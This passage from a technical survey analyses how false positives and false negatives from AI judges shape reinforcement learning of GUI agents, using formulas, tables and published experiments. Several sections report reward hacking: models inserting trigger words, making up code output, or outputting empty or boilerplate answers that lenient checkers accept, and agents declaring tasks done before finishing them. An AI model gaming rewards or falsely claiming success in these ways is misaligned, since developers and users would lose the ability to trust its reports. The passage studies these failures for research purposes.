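The figure is lower when errors cluster within a group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined almost 25,000 groups of eight answers to maths problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors in the same group. If false positives clustered this strongly, only about 23% of groups of failures would contain at least one, under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial). In about 2% of groups of failures, the judge would accept all eight attempts and the rewards would be equal, so only about 21% would reinforce some of the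 failures. The 38% would therefore fall to about 14%. However, the affected groups would contain about three false positives on average, and these might well share the same flaw.

In the extreme case, the judge gives every failure in a group the same verdict, so a group containing only failures gets equal rewards and produces no update. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) calculates what happens to groups that mix successes and failures if the judge also gives every success in a group the same verdict. With both error rates at 10%, 81% of these groups keep the correct advantages, 18% lose them because all the rewards become equal, and 1% have them reversed.

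Xin's correlation comes from rule-based maths checkers and partly reflects differences in difficulty between problems, so it may not carry over to GUI judges. A GUI judge's errors will cluster if it overlooks the same unsaved file in every attempt at a task, but they may not if the wording of one attempt's final message misleads it.

### Dropping groups with equal rewards

Yang and colleagues' practice of dropping groups whose rewards are all equal comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DAPO's method, dynamic sampling, also draws new groups until the batch is full. Adding it raised the score on a competition maths test from 42 to 50. *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) applies the same kind of filter to a phone agent.

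DAPO's rewards came from comparing an answer with a known integer, which leaves little room for error. With a vision-language model as the judge, the filter goes by verdicts that may be wrong. A group of eight failures should drop out, but it stays in if the judge accepts one of them. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the effect looks like this, again assuming independent errors:

| Judge | Groups that pass the filter | Groups sampled for each one kept | Kept groups that reward only failures |
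|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 34% | 3.0 | none |
| 90% recall, 10% false-positive rate | 70% | 1.4 | 56% |
| 50% recall, no false positives | 18% | 5.5 | none |

The judge with false positives fills a batch twice as fast as the perfect judge, so training looks more efficient, but in more than half of the batch it rewards only failures. Without dynamic sampling, 30% of the batch would have no effect. Dynamic sampling replaces that 30% with more good and bad groups in the same ratio.

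Impossible tasks make this worse. A perfect judge gives every attempt at such a task a reward of 0, so the task never enters a batch. With a 10% false-positive rate, 57% of the task's groups pass the filter, and every positive reward in them is false. This matters when a language model invents the training tasks, because some may be impossible without anyone noticing.

False negatives cause a different problem by increasing the number of attempts needed to fill a batch. The strict judge in the table needs almost twice as many as the perfect one, a serious drawback when each attempt involves operating a real device or an emulator. Hard tasks are also affected most. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that dynamic sampling already tends to discard hard tasks, because a group of fixed size often contains no success. With 50% recall, the share of groups that dynamic sampling keeps falls from 34% to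 18% on a task that the agent completes 5% of the time, but only from 99% to 90% on one that it completes half the time.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that on hard tasks, the dynamic-sampling filter greatly increases the average penalty on wrong answers but barely changes the average reward for right ones. A right answer to a hard problem is nearly always in a mixed group, which the filter keeps. A wrong answer is usually in a group with no right ones, so removing those groups leaves mainly the wrong answers that carry a penalty. A success that the judge misses counts as a wrong answer. If it was the only success in its group, it is not penalized as long as the judge rejects all seven failures. At a 10% false-positive rate, the judge accepts at least one of them 52% of the time. Reducing false positives therefore also protects some missed successes from being penalized.

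### Every action gets the credit

*ClawGUI* (2026), a framework for training GUI agents, points out that an early misclick gets as much credit as the decisive final action because every action shares the advantage of the whole attempt. When the judge wrongly accepts an attempt, the action that ended it also gets that shared credit.

One web task in Lù and colleagues' study was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent added the right product to the cart, reported that it had found the cereal and stopped without paying. The judge accepted the attempt, writing that the agent had purchased the cereal. If this were the only accepted attempt in a group of eight, every action in the attempt would get an advantage of +2.65, including the message that ended the run too early.

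Some of that credit cancels out. If all eight attempts opened the cereal category in the same way, that action gets +2.65 once and −0.38 seven times, which adds up to zero. The update therefore mostly reinforces whatever set the accepted attempt apart. If the other seven never found the product, the update reinforces the correct steps of finding it and adding it to the cart, but also the mistake of stopping there. GRPO can't separate the correct steps from the mistake because each attempt gets only one reward.

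A false positive on a near miss can thus teach the agent the correct early steps, as would rejection fine-tuning on the same attempt. But it also makes the agent more likely to declare success on the screen where it should have checked out. As the agent stops there more often, fewer of its attempts complete the purchase, so the judge has fewer chances to reward the right ending.

This kind of false positive made up two thirds of the judges' errors on OSReward. Agents may also learn to stop early even without judge errors. *MobileGUI-RL* reports that agents trained with rare rewards often abandon difficult tasks, and it adds a penalty that is larger the earlier the agent stops. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) observes that a success-or-failure reward can't distinguish an attempt that ended too soon from one that went off course.

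Several groups give credit to individual steps instead. *ClawGUI* replaced GRPO with a method that compares actions taken from the same intermediate state, and success on a set of phone tasks rose from 14.5% to 17.1%. This method still values each step by the rewards that follow it, so a false reward at the end would also affect earlier steps. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) gives positive credit only to steps that reach a milestone, which should exclude a premature stop unless the system mistakes the stop for a milestone.

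*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) has the judge rate every action as necessary, harmless but useless, or harmful. A judge could then approve the search for the cereal and mark down the early stop. But it would have to detect that the agent never paid, which the judge in Lù and colleagues' example failed to do.

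## Do false positives only slow learning, or change what is learned?

If false positives are spread randomly across all kinds of failure, they mostly slow learning. But if the judge keeps accepting the same kind of failure, the agent can learn to produce that failure. Most of the evidence for this comes from mathematics, code and games, where researchers can compare a faulty reward with a correct one, so applying it to GUI agents requires some inference.

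### One success and one failure

Li and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which an attempt can end in only two ways, one a success and the other a failure. The agent succeeds with probability p, and its average reward is

average reward = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

which rearranges to

average reward = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × p

The agent is trained to raise the average reward, and p is the only part of this expression that it controls. The average update therefore pushes p up in proportion to recall minus the false-positive rate, a difference called Youden's index (J). When J is 0.7, the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect judge but is 70% as large.

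Suppose a developer makes the judge stricter, so that recall falls by δ and the false-positive rate falls by Δ. Li and colleagues derive two conditions:

- Precision rises if recall × Δ is greater than false-positive rate × δ.
- J rises if Δ is greater than δ.

Making a judge stricter raises its precision more easily than it raises J, its recall minus its false-positive rate. If a judge goes from 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate to 80% and 15%, its precision on an agent that succeeds 10% of the time rises from 33% to 37%, but J falls from 0.70 to 0.65. A larger share of the rewards is correct, but the average update is weaker.

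OS-Themis, a judging system by Li and colleagues, meets both conditions. One of its models checks the evidence for flaws before the final verdict. Adding this model lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3% and, judging by the published precision, lowered the false-positive rate from about 15% to 6%. J rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76.

Li and colleagues conclude that once recall is high, it is worth giving up a little recall for a larger cut in false positives. The derivation supports this, but it would equally support accepting a few more false positives for a larger gain in recall. A one-percentage-point rise in either error rate lowers J by the same amount, so the derivation doesn't show that false positives are worse than false negatives.

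### Speed and direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, carry out a similar analysis for GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. They find that the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of all attempts, σ is √(q(1 − q)). In terms of the agent's success rate p, their formula is

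speed at which p changes = learning rate × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way the success rate moves. The success rate rises when J is positive, has no tendency to move either way when J is zero, and falls when J is negative, as the agent unlearns what it could do. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", because the success rate eventually approaches 100% however many mistakes the judge makes, provided the agent succeeds at least occasionally to begin with.

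One study tested this on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. The researchers checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
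| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction. The claim about the final level is untested because training stopped after two passes through the data, when all the noisy runs were still behind the clean one. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where those runs would have ended.

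The prediction also changes if training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the agent back towards its starting version. The agent settles where the push from the rewards balances that pull, and a smaller J weakens the push. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with this penalty, random errors lower the final success rate however long training lasts. This matters for GUI agents because Li and colleagues used a KL penalty in their largest training run, though not in their smaller ones.

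Random errors also harm some models more than others, and J doesn't account for the difference. In maths experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, 10% false positives and 20% false negatives reduced Qwen3-4B's final score from 52.2% to 39.5%, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 52.8% to 51.0%. Gupta and Joshi describe another maths study, by Lv and colleagues, in which one Qwen model lost less than four points when the rewards on 40% of questions were flipped, while a Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

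### Which error slows learning more?

J weights false positives and false negatives equally, but σ does not. The table below gives J / σ, calculated from the formula, for a judge with a J of 0.8. In one column, the judge accepts every success but also 20% of failures, and in the other, it rejects every failure but also 20% of successes.

| Agent's success rate | Perfect judge | Only false positives | Only false negatives |
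|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.05 | 1.97 | 8.98 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.78 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.95 | 1.78 |
| 99% | 10.05 | 8.98 | 1.97 |

When the agent succeeds 10% of the time, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do. The judge that makes false positives accepts 28% of attempts, compared with 8% for the judge that makes false negatives. Its rewards therefore vary more, and dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks every advantage. At a 90% success rate, false negatives slow learning more, and at 50% the two errors slow it equally.

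By this formula, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% takes nearly 30% more updates with the false-positive judge than with the false-negative judge. The reverse is true from 50% to 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes the same number of updates with either judge. Which error slows training more therefore depends on the starting and final success rates.

Rad and colleagues derive a related result for the end of training. If the judge never rejects a success, the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of updates, but if it rejects some successes, the failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/t. Once failures are rare, cutting them to a tenth takes about three times as many updates in total with perfect recall and about ten times as many with false negatives. The rates differ because, with perfect recall, nearly every attempt late in training earns a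 reward, so σ shrinks and the occasional rejected failure gets a large penalty. False negatives keep σ from shrinking that far.

In the two coding runs with a J of 0.3, the model trained with only false negatives solved 16.0% of problems, and the one trained with only false positives solved 14.6%. Rad and colleagues say this supports their result about the end of training, but that result predicts slower learning with false negatives. The start of training explains the difference better. At a success rate of 13%, J / σ is 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. This is a single pair of settings on one model, so it only weakly supports the paper's advice that false positives are "especially dangerous".

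The formula also exaggerates the difference for the group sizes that developers commonly use. It assumes very large groups, in which a lone success can get a very large advantage. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65. At a 10% success rate, averaging over all possible groups of eight gives 1.59 with only false positives and 1.91 with only false negatives, while the formula gives 1.78 and 2.95. Even at a 1% success rate, the averages for groups of eight are 1.67 and 2.09. False positives are still the more harmful error for a weak agent, but by about a quarter rather than several times.

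The difference disappears with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, without that division, random errors of either kind shrink the average update by exactly the factor J. So when errors are random, the case against false positives is modest and applies mainly to agents that usually fail.

### When the judge favours one kind of failure

The formula assumes that the judge accepts every kind of failure equally often, which real judges don't.

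Suppose that in the text message task, the agent either sends the message correctly, sends it to a wrong number, or never sends it. The judge accepts 90% of the correct attempts, 95% of those with a wrong number and 5% of those that send nothing. The rate is slightly lower for correct attempts than for wrong numbers because some correct attempts end on the home screen. Assume that each outcome becomes more or less common at a rate proportional to the gap between its acceptance rate and the average.

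| | Start | Success rate at its peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent correctly | 30% | 69% | 50% |
| Sent to a wrong number | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Not sent | 60% | under 2% | almost 0 |
| Attempts the judge accepts | 40% | 90% | 93% |
| False-positive rate | 18% | 90% | 95% |
| J | 0.72 | 0 | −0.05 |

Training works well at first. The agent leaves the message unsent less often, and both of the other outcomes become more common. Once unsent messages are nearly gone, almost every attempt either sends the message correctly or sends it to a wrong number, and the judge accepts the wrong-number attempts slightly more often. The success rate then declines, and with enough training almost every message goes to a wrong number. The share of attempts that the judge accepts rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

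Under Rad and colleagues' rule, which still holds at every moment, the success rate rises while J is positive and falls once J is negative. But J changes during training because it depends on the mix of failures, and training removes the ones that the judge catches. A J of 0.72 measured before training therefore soon becomes outdated.

In Sun and colleagues' results on OSReward, a judge's J depends heavily on the kind of failure. Qwen3-VL-235B has a J of 0.54 on the full benchmark. OSReward-Hard, the subset of difficult cases, contains 198 of the 579 failures, so we can separate them from the rest. The judge accepted nearly all of these hard failures, as it did nearly all successes, but only about 18% of the other, ordinary failures. Its J is therefore 0.81 against ordinary failures and less than 0.02 against hard ones. By the reasoning above, an agent trained with this judge would quickly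 learn to avoid ordinary failures but would have almost no incentive to turn a convincing failure into a success.

With successes taken only from the hard subset, the judge's J is 0.002 and the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B's is 0.003. Claude Opus 4.8 has a J of 0.39, about half its value on the full benchmark. None of the 27 judges has a negative J on OSReward-Hard, so there is no evidence from the benchmark that any of them favors failures overall. But GRPO compares attempts within a single task, and a J that averages close to zero over many tasks is probably negative on some of them.

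### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on arithmetic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error also depends on some feature of the question or answer, such as a particular word, so a model may learn to trigger or avoid it.

One study trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The study then introduced specific faults into the checker.

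| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects every right answer written in English | a long delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | improvement stops early |
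| Accepts any answer containing "python" | collapse to almost no right answers |

The case of English answers is the most striking evidence that systematic false negatives need not stop learning. The checker initially rejected nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector, so both could then earn rewards for right answers. Because the models could avoid false negatives while still solving the task, they learned more slowly but did not learn to give wrong answers.

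The same kind of false positive can have different results depending on which of the two keywords is rewarded. With "Certainly", the model mostly put the word at the start of an otherwise sound solution. With "python", it began to write code and then made up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. Once a model earned a reward for every answer, its reward no longer depended on correct arithmetic, and with "python" the rewarded habit also made its answers worse.

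Egashira and colleagues explain most of the variation by how often the model already produces the trigger and whether answers containing it are right more or less often than other answers to the same question. Both can be measured before training. Common triggers led to collapse when they went with wrong answers and to a plateau when they went with right ones. Rare triggers that went with wrong answers faded away.

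By these two measures, premature stopping is a dangerous false positive for GUI agents, because it is common and always means failure. Unlike in the case of the invented code output, however, a GUI agent's successful attempts share most of their steps with the premature ones, so performance may be more likely to plateau than to collapse.

A lower false-positive rate doesn't guarantee a better result either. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, which roughly halved the range of accepted wrong answers. The second checker produced worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Neither the initial false-positive rate nor J would have revealed this.

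### Do real judges cause the same problems?

Egashira and colleagues introduced faults deliberately, but ordinary language-model judges already have some. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge accepted answers that merely opened with a phrase suggesting careful reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, on maths problems, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

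False positives seem to have done less damage in a coding study that Gupta and Joshi cite, where incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the reward during training by about eight points but did not change performance on new problems, and they did not become more common over 800 updates. The model apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys, which reward one particular wrong answer and reject the right one. They argue that some earlier claims of robustness to noise arose because the supposedly noisy data contained correct labels. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, performance in the maths experiments fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of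 them were. A model can't exploit such errors with a single trick, because the rewarded wrong answer differs from question to question.

A positive J does not guarantee progress with a real judge. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. On a balanced test, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. Random errors at that level should only have slowed learning, so the judges' errors probably either were systematic or became more frequent as the model changed.

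GUI judges seem to make many systematic errors too. Sun and colleagues found that different judge models tend to fail on the same difficult trajectories, which would not happen if their errors were random. The usual result for random noise is therefore a best case for these judges.

The closest experiment to GUI training was done in games. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used vision-language models to score how well an agent's on-screen behaviour matched an instruction, and added these scores to the game's own rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents trained with these scores performed 41% to 49% worse than agents rewarded only for exploring new situations.

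To separate the two errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's scores with correct rewards for reaching each subgoal, then added controlled errors. One version withheld the reward at some subgoals. The other kept every correct reward but added a reward of 0.1 at some map locations that were not subgoals. The false positives harmed the agents more than the missing rewards did. The comparison is uneven, though, because there are far more map locations than subgoals, so the same percentage of each produces many more false rewards than missing ones. They also acknowledge that their games offer very few genuine rewards, which may exaggerate the effect of false ones.

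They support the result with a theorem about rewards that serve as estimates of future success. Overestimates, which false positives produce, can raise the limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible performance, while underestimates leave that limit unchanged. False positives can therefore weaken the guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that they do more damage than underestimates in every case.

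### When false negatives did more harm

In maths experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues used two existing reward models as judges. On a labelled sample, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The other, based on Llama 3.1, accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of right ones. These are the results on school maths problems, without any correction for the judges' errors:

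| Model and algorithm | Trained with AceMath | Trained with the Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | 52.5% | 64.0% |

AceMath, the judge with very few false positives, produced the weaker model in all three comparisons, by more than eleven points in one of them. Plesner and colleagues advise developers to put a judge's precision first, while Rad and colleagues maximise J. Gupta and Joshi list the choice between the two as an unresolved question. A developer following either rule would have picked AceMath. Its J is 0.59, against 0.46 for the other judge, and for a model that is right half the time its precision would be 97%, against 76%.

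The false negatives may have been systematic, for example if AceMath rejected correct answers written in a style that the small models found hard to change. The measured error rates may also be misleading, because El Mansouri and colleagues created the wrong answers in their sample by altering numbers in correct solutions, and a judge may spot such alterations more easily than a model's own mistakes. The two judges also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false negatives.

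Other maths studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey also found that false negatives lowered scores. In one, a rule-based checker rejected right answers because of their notation or format, and the model scored 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a second checker recovered many of those answers. Cai and colleagues (2025) simulated a checker whose false negatives depended on the format of the answer. The model scored 20.4 when trained on the faulty rewards and 31.2 when training corrected for them.

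A model can work around a false negative only if the checker accepts another way to succeed. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects every answer in a subject area, the model gets no useful signal there and can at best stay at its current level. Similarly, a GUI judge might reject every attempt at a certain type of task, perhaps because the result doesn't show on the screen. More training wouldn't help the agent with those tasks, even if the judge rarely accepted failures elsewhere.

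## What happened when agents were trained on judges of different precision?

Three studies of GUI agents measured the precision and recall of several judges and then trained a separate agent on each judge's rewards. Yang and colleagues did this on desktop tasks in 2025, and Li and colleagues on phone tasks in 2026. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the largest comparison, also on desktop tasks. In all three studies, the judge with the highest precision trained the best agent. But in the two later studies that judge also had the highest recall, so those results don't show whether precision or recall mattered.

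### Four reward designs for ZeroGUI

ZeroGUI, the system by Yang and colleagues, trains an agent first on tasks that GPT-4o invented and then on the test tasks themselves. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, supplies the reward in both stages, so no one has to label anything. The judge sees every screenshot but not the agent's written responses. The system queries it four times and gives a reward only if all four verdicts are "success". With this training, the success rate of UI-TARS-7B, an open-weight GUI agent, rose from 17.7% to 20.2% on the 369 desktop tasks of OSWorld. A much weaker agent, Aguvis-7B, went from 3.0% to 4.9%.

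To test the judge's design, the researchers labelled a random sample of UI-TARS-7B's attempts at the invented tasks by hand and ran four versions of the judge on them. They then trained an agent with each version and tested the agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the mail program Thunderbird and the media player VLC.

| What the judge sees | Queries | Precision | Recall | Trained agent's success rate |
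|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | one | 47.5% | 40.4% | low |
| All screenshots | one | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | one | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | four, unanimous | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Adding the agent's responses to the judge's input raised recall by almost 13 points but lowered precision by more than nine, and the agent trained with that judge got worse. Requiring four matching verdicts raised precision and lowered recall, and the agent improved. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm in training than false negatives.

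The comparison between one query and four is the best test of that conclusion because it is the only one that leaves the judge's input unchanged. Showing the judge the agent's responses changes the error rates, but it also gives the agent a new way to earn rewards. The agent can learn to make more convincing claims, and the false-positive rate measured before training would then be too low. This may partly explain the 24.0%.

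The labelled sample seems to have been small. All eight precision and recall percentages fit a sample with 47 successes, though they would also fit a multiple of 47. If there were 47, the one-query judge accepted 29 successes and 25 failures, and the four-query judge accepted 24 successes and 15 failures. The precision figures would then have standard errors of six to eight points, about as large as the difference in precision between the two judges.

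The test results are also noisy. About 80 OSWorld tasks use these three applications, so the gap between 25.6% and 27.2% is little more than one task. In the main experiments, repeated tests of the same agent on all 369 tasks had a standard deviation of about one point, which would be more than two points on 80 tasks. If each figure in the table is an average of four tests, as in the main experiments, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.7 points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap between one query and four.

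That calculation leaves out the variation between training runs, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Other design choices had effects of a similar size. Changing how the KL penalty was estimated moved the success rate by 1.1 points, and having GPT-4o invent tasks one at a time instead of ten at a time lowered it by 3.1 points.

### Does the theory predict this order?

In GRPO, the average advantage of a success over a failure is J / σ, where J is recall minus the false-positive rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If we assume that 30% of the labelled attempts succeeded, the table implies false-positive rates of 19% for the final screenshot, 23% for all screenshots, 40% with the agent's responses and 14% with four queries.

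These are the resulting values of J / σ, with the calculation repeated for success rates of 10% and 50%:

| Assumed success rate | Final screenshot | All screenshots | With responses | Four queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.27 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.72 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 50% | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.52 | 0.39 |

At 30%, the formula gives the observed order. J alone does not, because J is slightly higher with one query (0.39) than with four (0.37). The judge with four queries ranks higher in the formula only because it accepts fewer attempts, which makes σ smaller.

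At 10%, the three judges that see all the screenshots are within about 2% of one another, so the formula predicts almost no difference between the agents. At 50%, it predicts that two of the judges would make their agents worse. The reason the assumption matters so much is that a precision of 44% is impressive if only one attempt in ten succeeded, but worse than guessing if half of them did. The formula can be rewritten to show this:

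J / σ = (precision − success rate) × √(share accepted / share rejected) / (success rate × (1 − success rate))

The denominator is the same for every judge, so they differ in how far their precision exceeds the success rate and how many attempts they accept. With a success rate of 30%, going from one query to four raises that excess by a third, from 24 points to 31 or 32, which more than makes up for the smaller number of accepted attempts. With a success rate of 10%, the excess rises by less than a fifth, which only offsets the drop in accepted attempts.

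The real success rate of the sample is hard to guess. For example, 47 successes would be a rate of 47% in a sample of 100 attempts, but 24% in a sample of 200. The ablation is therefore compatible with the theory but tests it only weakly.

The results for Aguvis-7B suggest that training can tolerate many false rewards. If the judge also had 51% recall and a 14% false-positive rate on this agent's attempts, and 3% of those attempts succeeded, only about one reward in ten would have gone to a real success. The agent still improved, as the theory predicts when J is positive. But its success rate on the invented tasks may have been higher than 3%, which would have made the rewards more reliable.

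### Learning to attempt the impossible

Thirty of the OSWorld tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes them by reporting that they can't be done. UI-TARS-7B improved by 4.5 points on the feasible tasks but only 2.5 points overall, so it must have got worse at the impossible ones. The published averages imply that it recognised about 90% of them before training and about 70% afterwards.

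Yang and colleagues suggest two causes. The judge may lack the knowledge of the software needed to identify impossible tasks, and false positives may make the agent overconfident. Both would lead to rewards for attempts that look plausible but can't have succeeded.

They reduced the problem by adding deliberately impossible tasks to the training set. On tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC, an agent trained without them recognised 22.1% of the impossible tasks, and one trained with them recognised 41.3%. Success on feasible tasks barely changed, at 24.2% and 25.4%. The researchers did not report this breakdown for the four judges, so we can't tell whether training on the judge with fewer false positives also did less damage to the agent's ability to recognise impossible tasks.

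### Four judges on phone tasks

Li and colleagues trained two agents, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with four judges and tested them on AndroidWorld. One judge was SEAgent's critic, an open-source model trained to grade GUI attempts. Another was their version of the ZeroGUI judge, running on Qwen3-VL-235B. The other two were their own system, OS-Themis, running on a small model and a large one. OS-Themis splits an attempt into milestones and checks each one. The precision and recall figures come from their benchmark, OGRBench.

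| Judge | Precision | Recall | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | – | – | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 89.7% | 26.1% | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI-style | 85.5% | 70.9% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, 8B model | 86.3% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235B model | 92.8% | 82.3% | 51.3% | 54.7% |

Two results look odd. SEAgent's critic misses almost three quarters of successes, yet the 4B agent trained on it did better than the one trained on the ZeroGUI-style judge. With the 8B agents, the order was reversed. The ZeroGUI-style judge and the smaller version of OS-Themis have almost the same precision and recall, but the 4B agents trained on them scored 46.1% and 50.9%, respectively.

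The second puzzle has a partial explanation. The benchmark scores cover all platforms, while the agents trained only on phones. On the 188 phone attempts in the benchmark, the judges were far apart:

| Judge, phone attempts only | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | 85.7% | 18.4% | 3% |
| ZeroGUI-style | 79.3% | 89.8% | 26% |
| OS-Themis, 8B model | 92.8% | 78.6% | 7% |

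The ZeroGUI-style judge accepted 23 of the 90 failed phone attempts, and OS-Themis with the small model accepted six. OS-Themis had about 11 points lower recall, but both agents trained on it did better. This supports putting precision first, but J / σ also predicts it. For an agent that succeeds in 45% of its attempts, J / σ would be 1.47 with OS-Themis and 1.29 with the ZeroGUI-style judge.

SEAgent's result is harder to explain. Its J / σ would be only 0.50, so its agents should have learned much more slowly than those trained on the ZeroGUI-style judge. If every task were equally hard, SEAgent's critic would reject all four attempts in 65% of groups, leaving those groups without a reward. The other two judges would give mixed rewards in more than 80% of groups.

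Some of the improvement may have come from a format penalty rather than the judge. Agents in these runs also lost a point whenever their output broke the required format. This penalty could produce an update even in a group with no accepted attempts, and an agent that makes fewer formatting errors may complete more tasks. All the trained agents would benefit from that, whichever judge they had.

Chance could also explain these differences. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so each one is worth 0.86 points, and SEAgent's lead on the 4B agent and its deficit on the 8B agent are two tasks each. If two agents get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about four points. Even the 4.8-point gap between the ZeroGUI-style judge and the smaller OS-Themis would then be slightly more than one standard error.

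The runs were also short. Each used 96 training tasks, with four attempts per task in each of four passes, for a total of about 1,500 attempts. The success rate on 64 separate validation tasks fluctuated noticeably during training, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of tasks. They trained each agent separately from the same starting point but report no repeated runs.

Still, OS-Themis beat both alternatives on both agents, whichever model it ran on. This consistency is more convincing than any single gap, although all the gaps come from the same 116 tasks. The advantage of the large version of OS-Themis over the small one was much less clear. The large version has better precision and recall on the benchmark, but the agents trained on it scored only 0.4 and 1.3 points higher than those trained on the small version.

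The ZeroGUI-style judge is not a fair substitute for the original ZeroGUI judge. Li and colleagues gave it only the last two screenshots and state that this matches the original configuration, but Yang and colleagues gave their judge every screenshot. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a judge with only the final screenshot had much lower precision and recall. The comparison shows that OS-Themis trained better agents than a judge with two screenshots, but it does not show how OS-Themis would compare with ZeroGUI's own design.

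A longer run, with 1,024 training tasks and the large version of OS-Themis as the judge, raised the 4B agent's AndroidWorld score from 45.3% to 55.6%, the biggest improvement in the study. This shows that training with a precise judge works, but not how much the precision contributed, because no other judge was used in a run of that length.

### Fine-tuning on filtered attempts

Li and colleagues also used judges to choose examples for fine-tuning. They collected 15,110 attempts in Android apps and filtered them separately with OS-Themis, the ZeroGUI-style judge, and a judge modelled on DigiRL, an earlier phone agent. The DigiRL-style judge goes through the screenshots in order until one appears to show the goal. Li and colleagues fine-tuned both agents on each filtered set and on the unfiltered set.

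Fine-tuning on the attempts that OS-Themis accepted improved the 4B agent by 6.9 points and the 8B agent by 5.0, clearly more than fine-tuning on those chosen by either of the other judges. Fine-tuning on all the attempts made both agents worse.

Using the unfiltered set is the same as using a judge that accepts everything. Such a judge would have no effect with GRPO, but it harmed performance in fine-tuning. This is the most direct evidence from GUI agents that high recall is not useful without precision.

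False positives may not account for all of that harm, because an agent that imitates all of its own attempts in the proportions in which they occur should, on average, stay about the same. Li and colleagues attribute the harm to noise in the data. Long failures may also contribute. A stuck agent often keeps going until it runs out of steps, so failures may make up a larger share of the training steps than of the attempts.

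The comparison between the three filters doesn't separate precision from recall either. Using Qwen3-VL-235B, OS-Themis judged about 92% of phone attempts correctly, compared with about 83% for the ZeroGUI-style judge and 70% for the DigiRL-style judge. A more accurate filter can improve the training set by removing more failures, keeping more successes, or both.

### A larger comparison on desktop tasks

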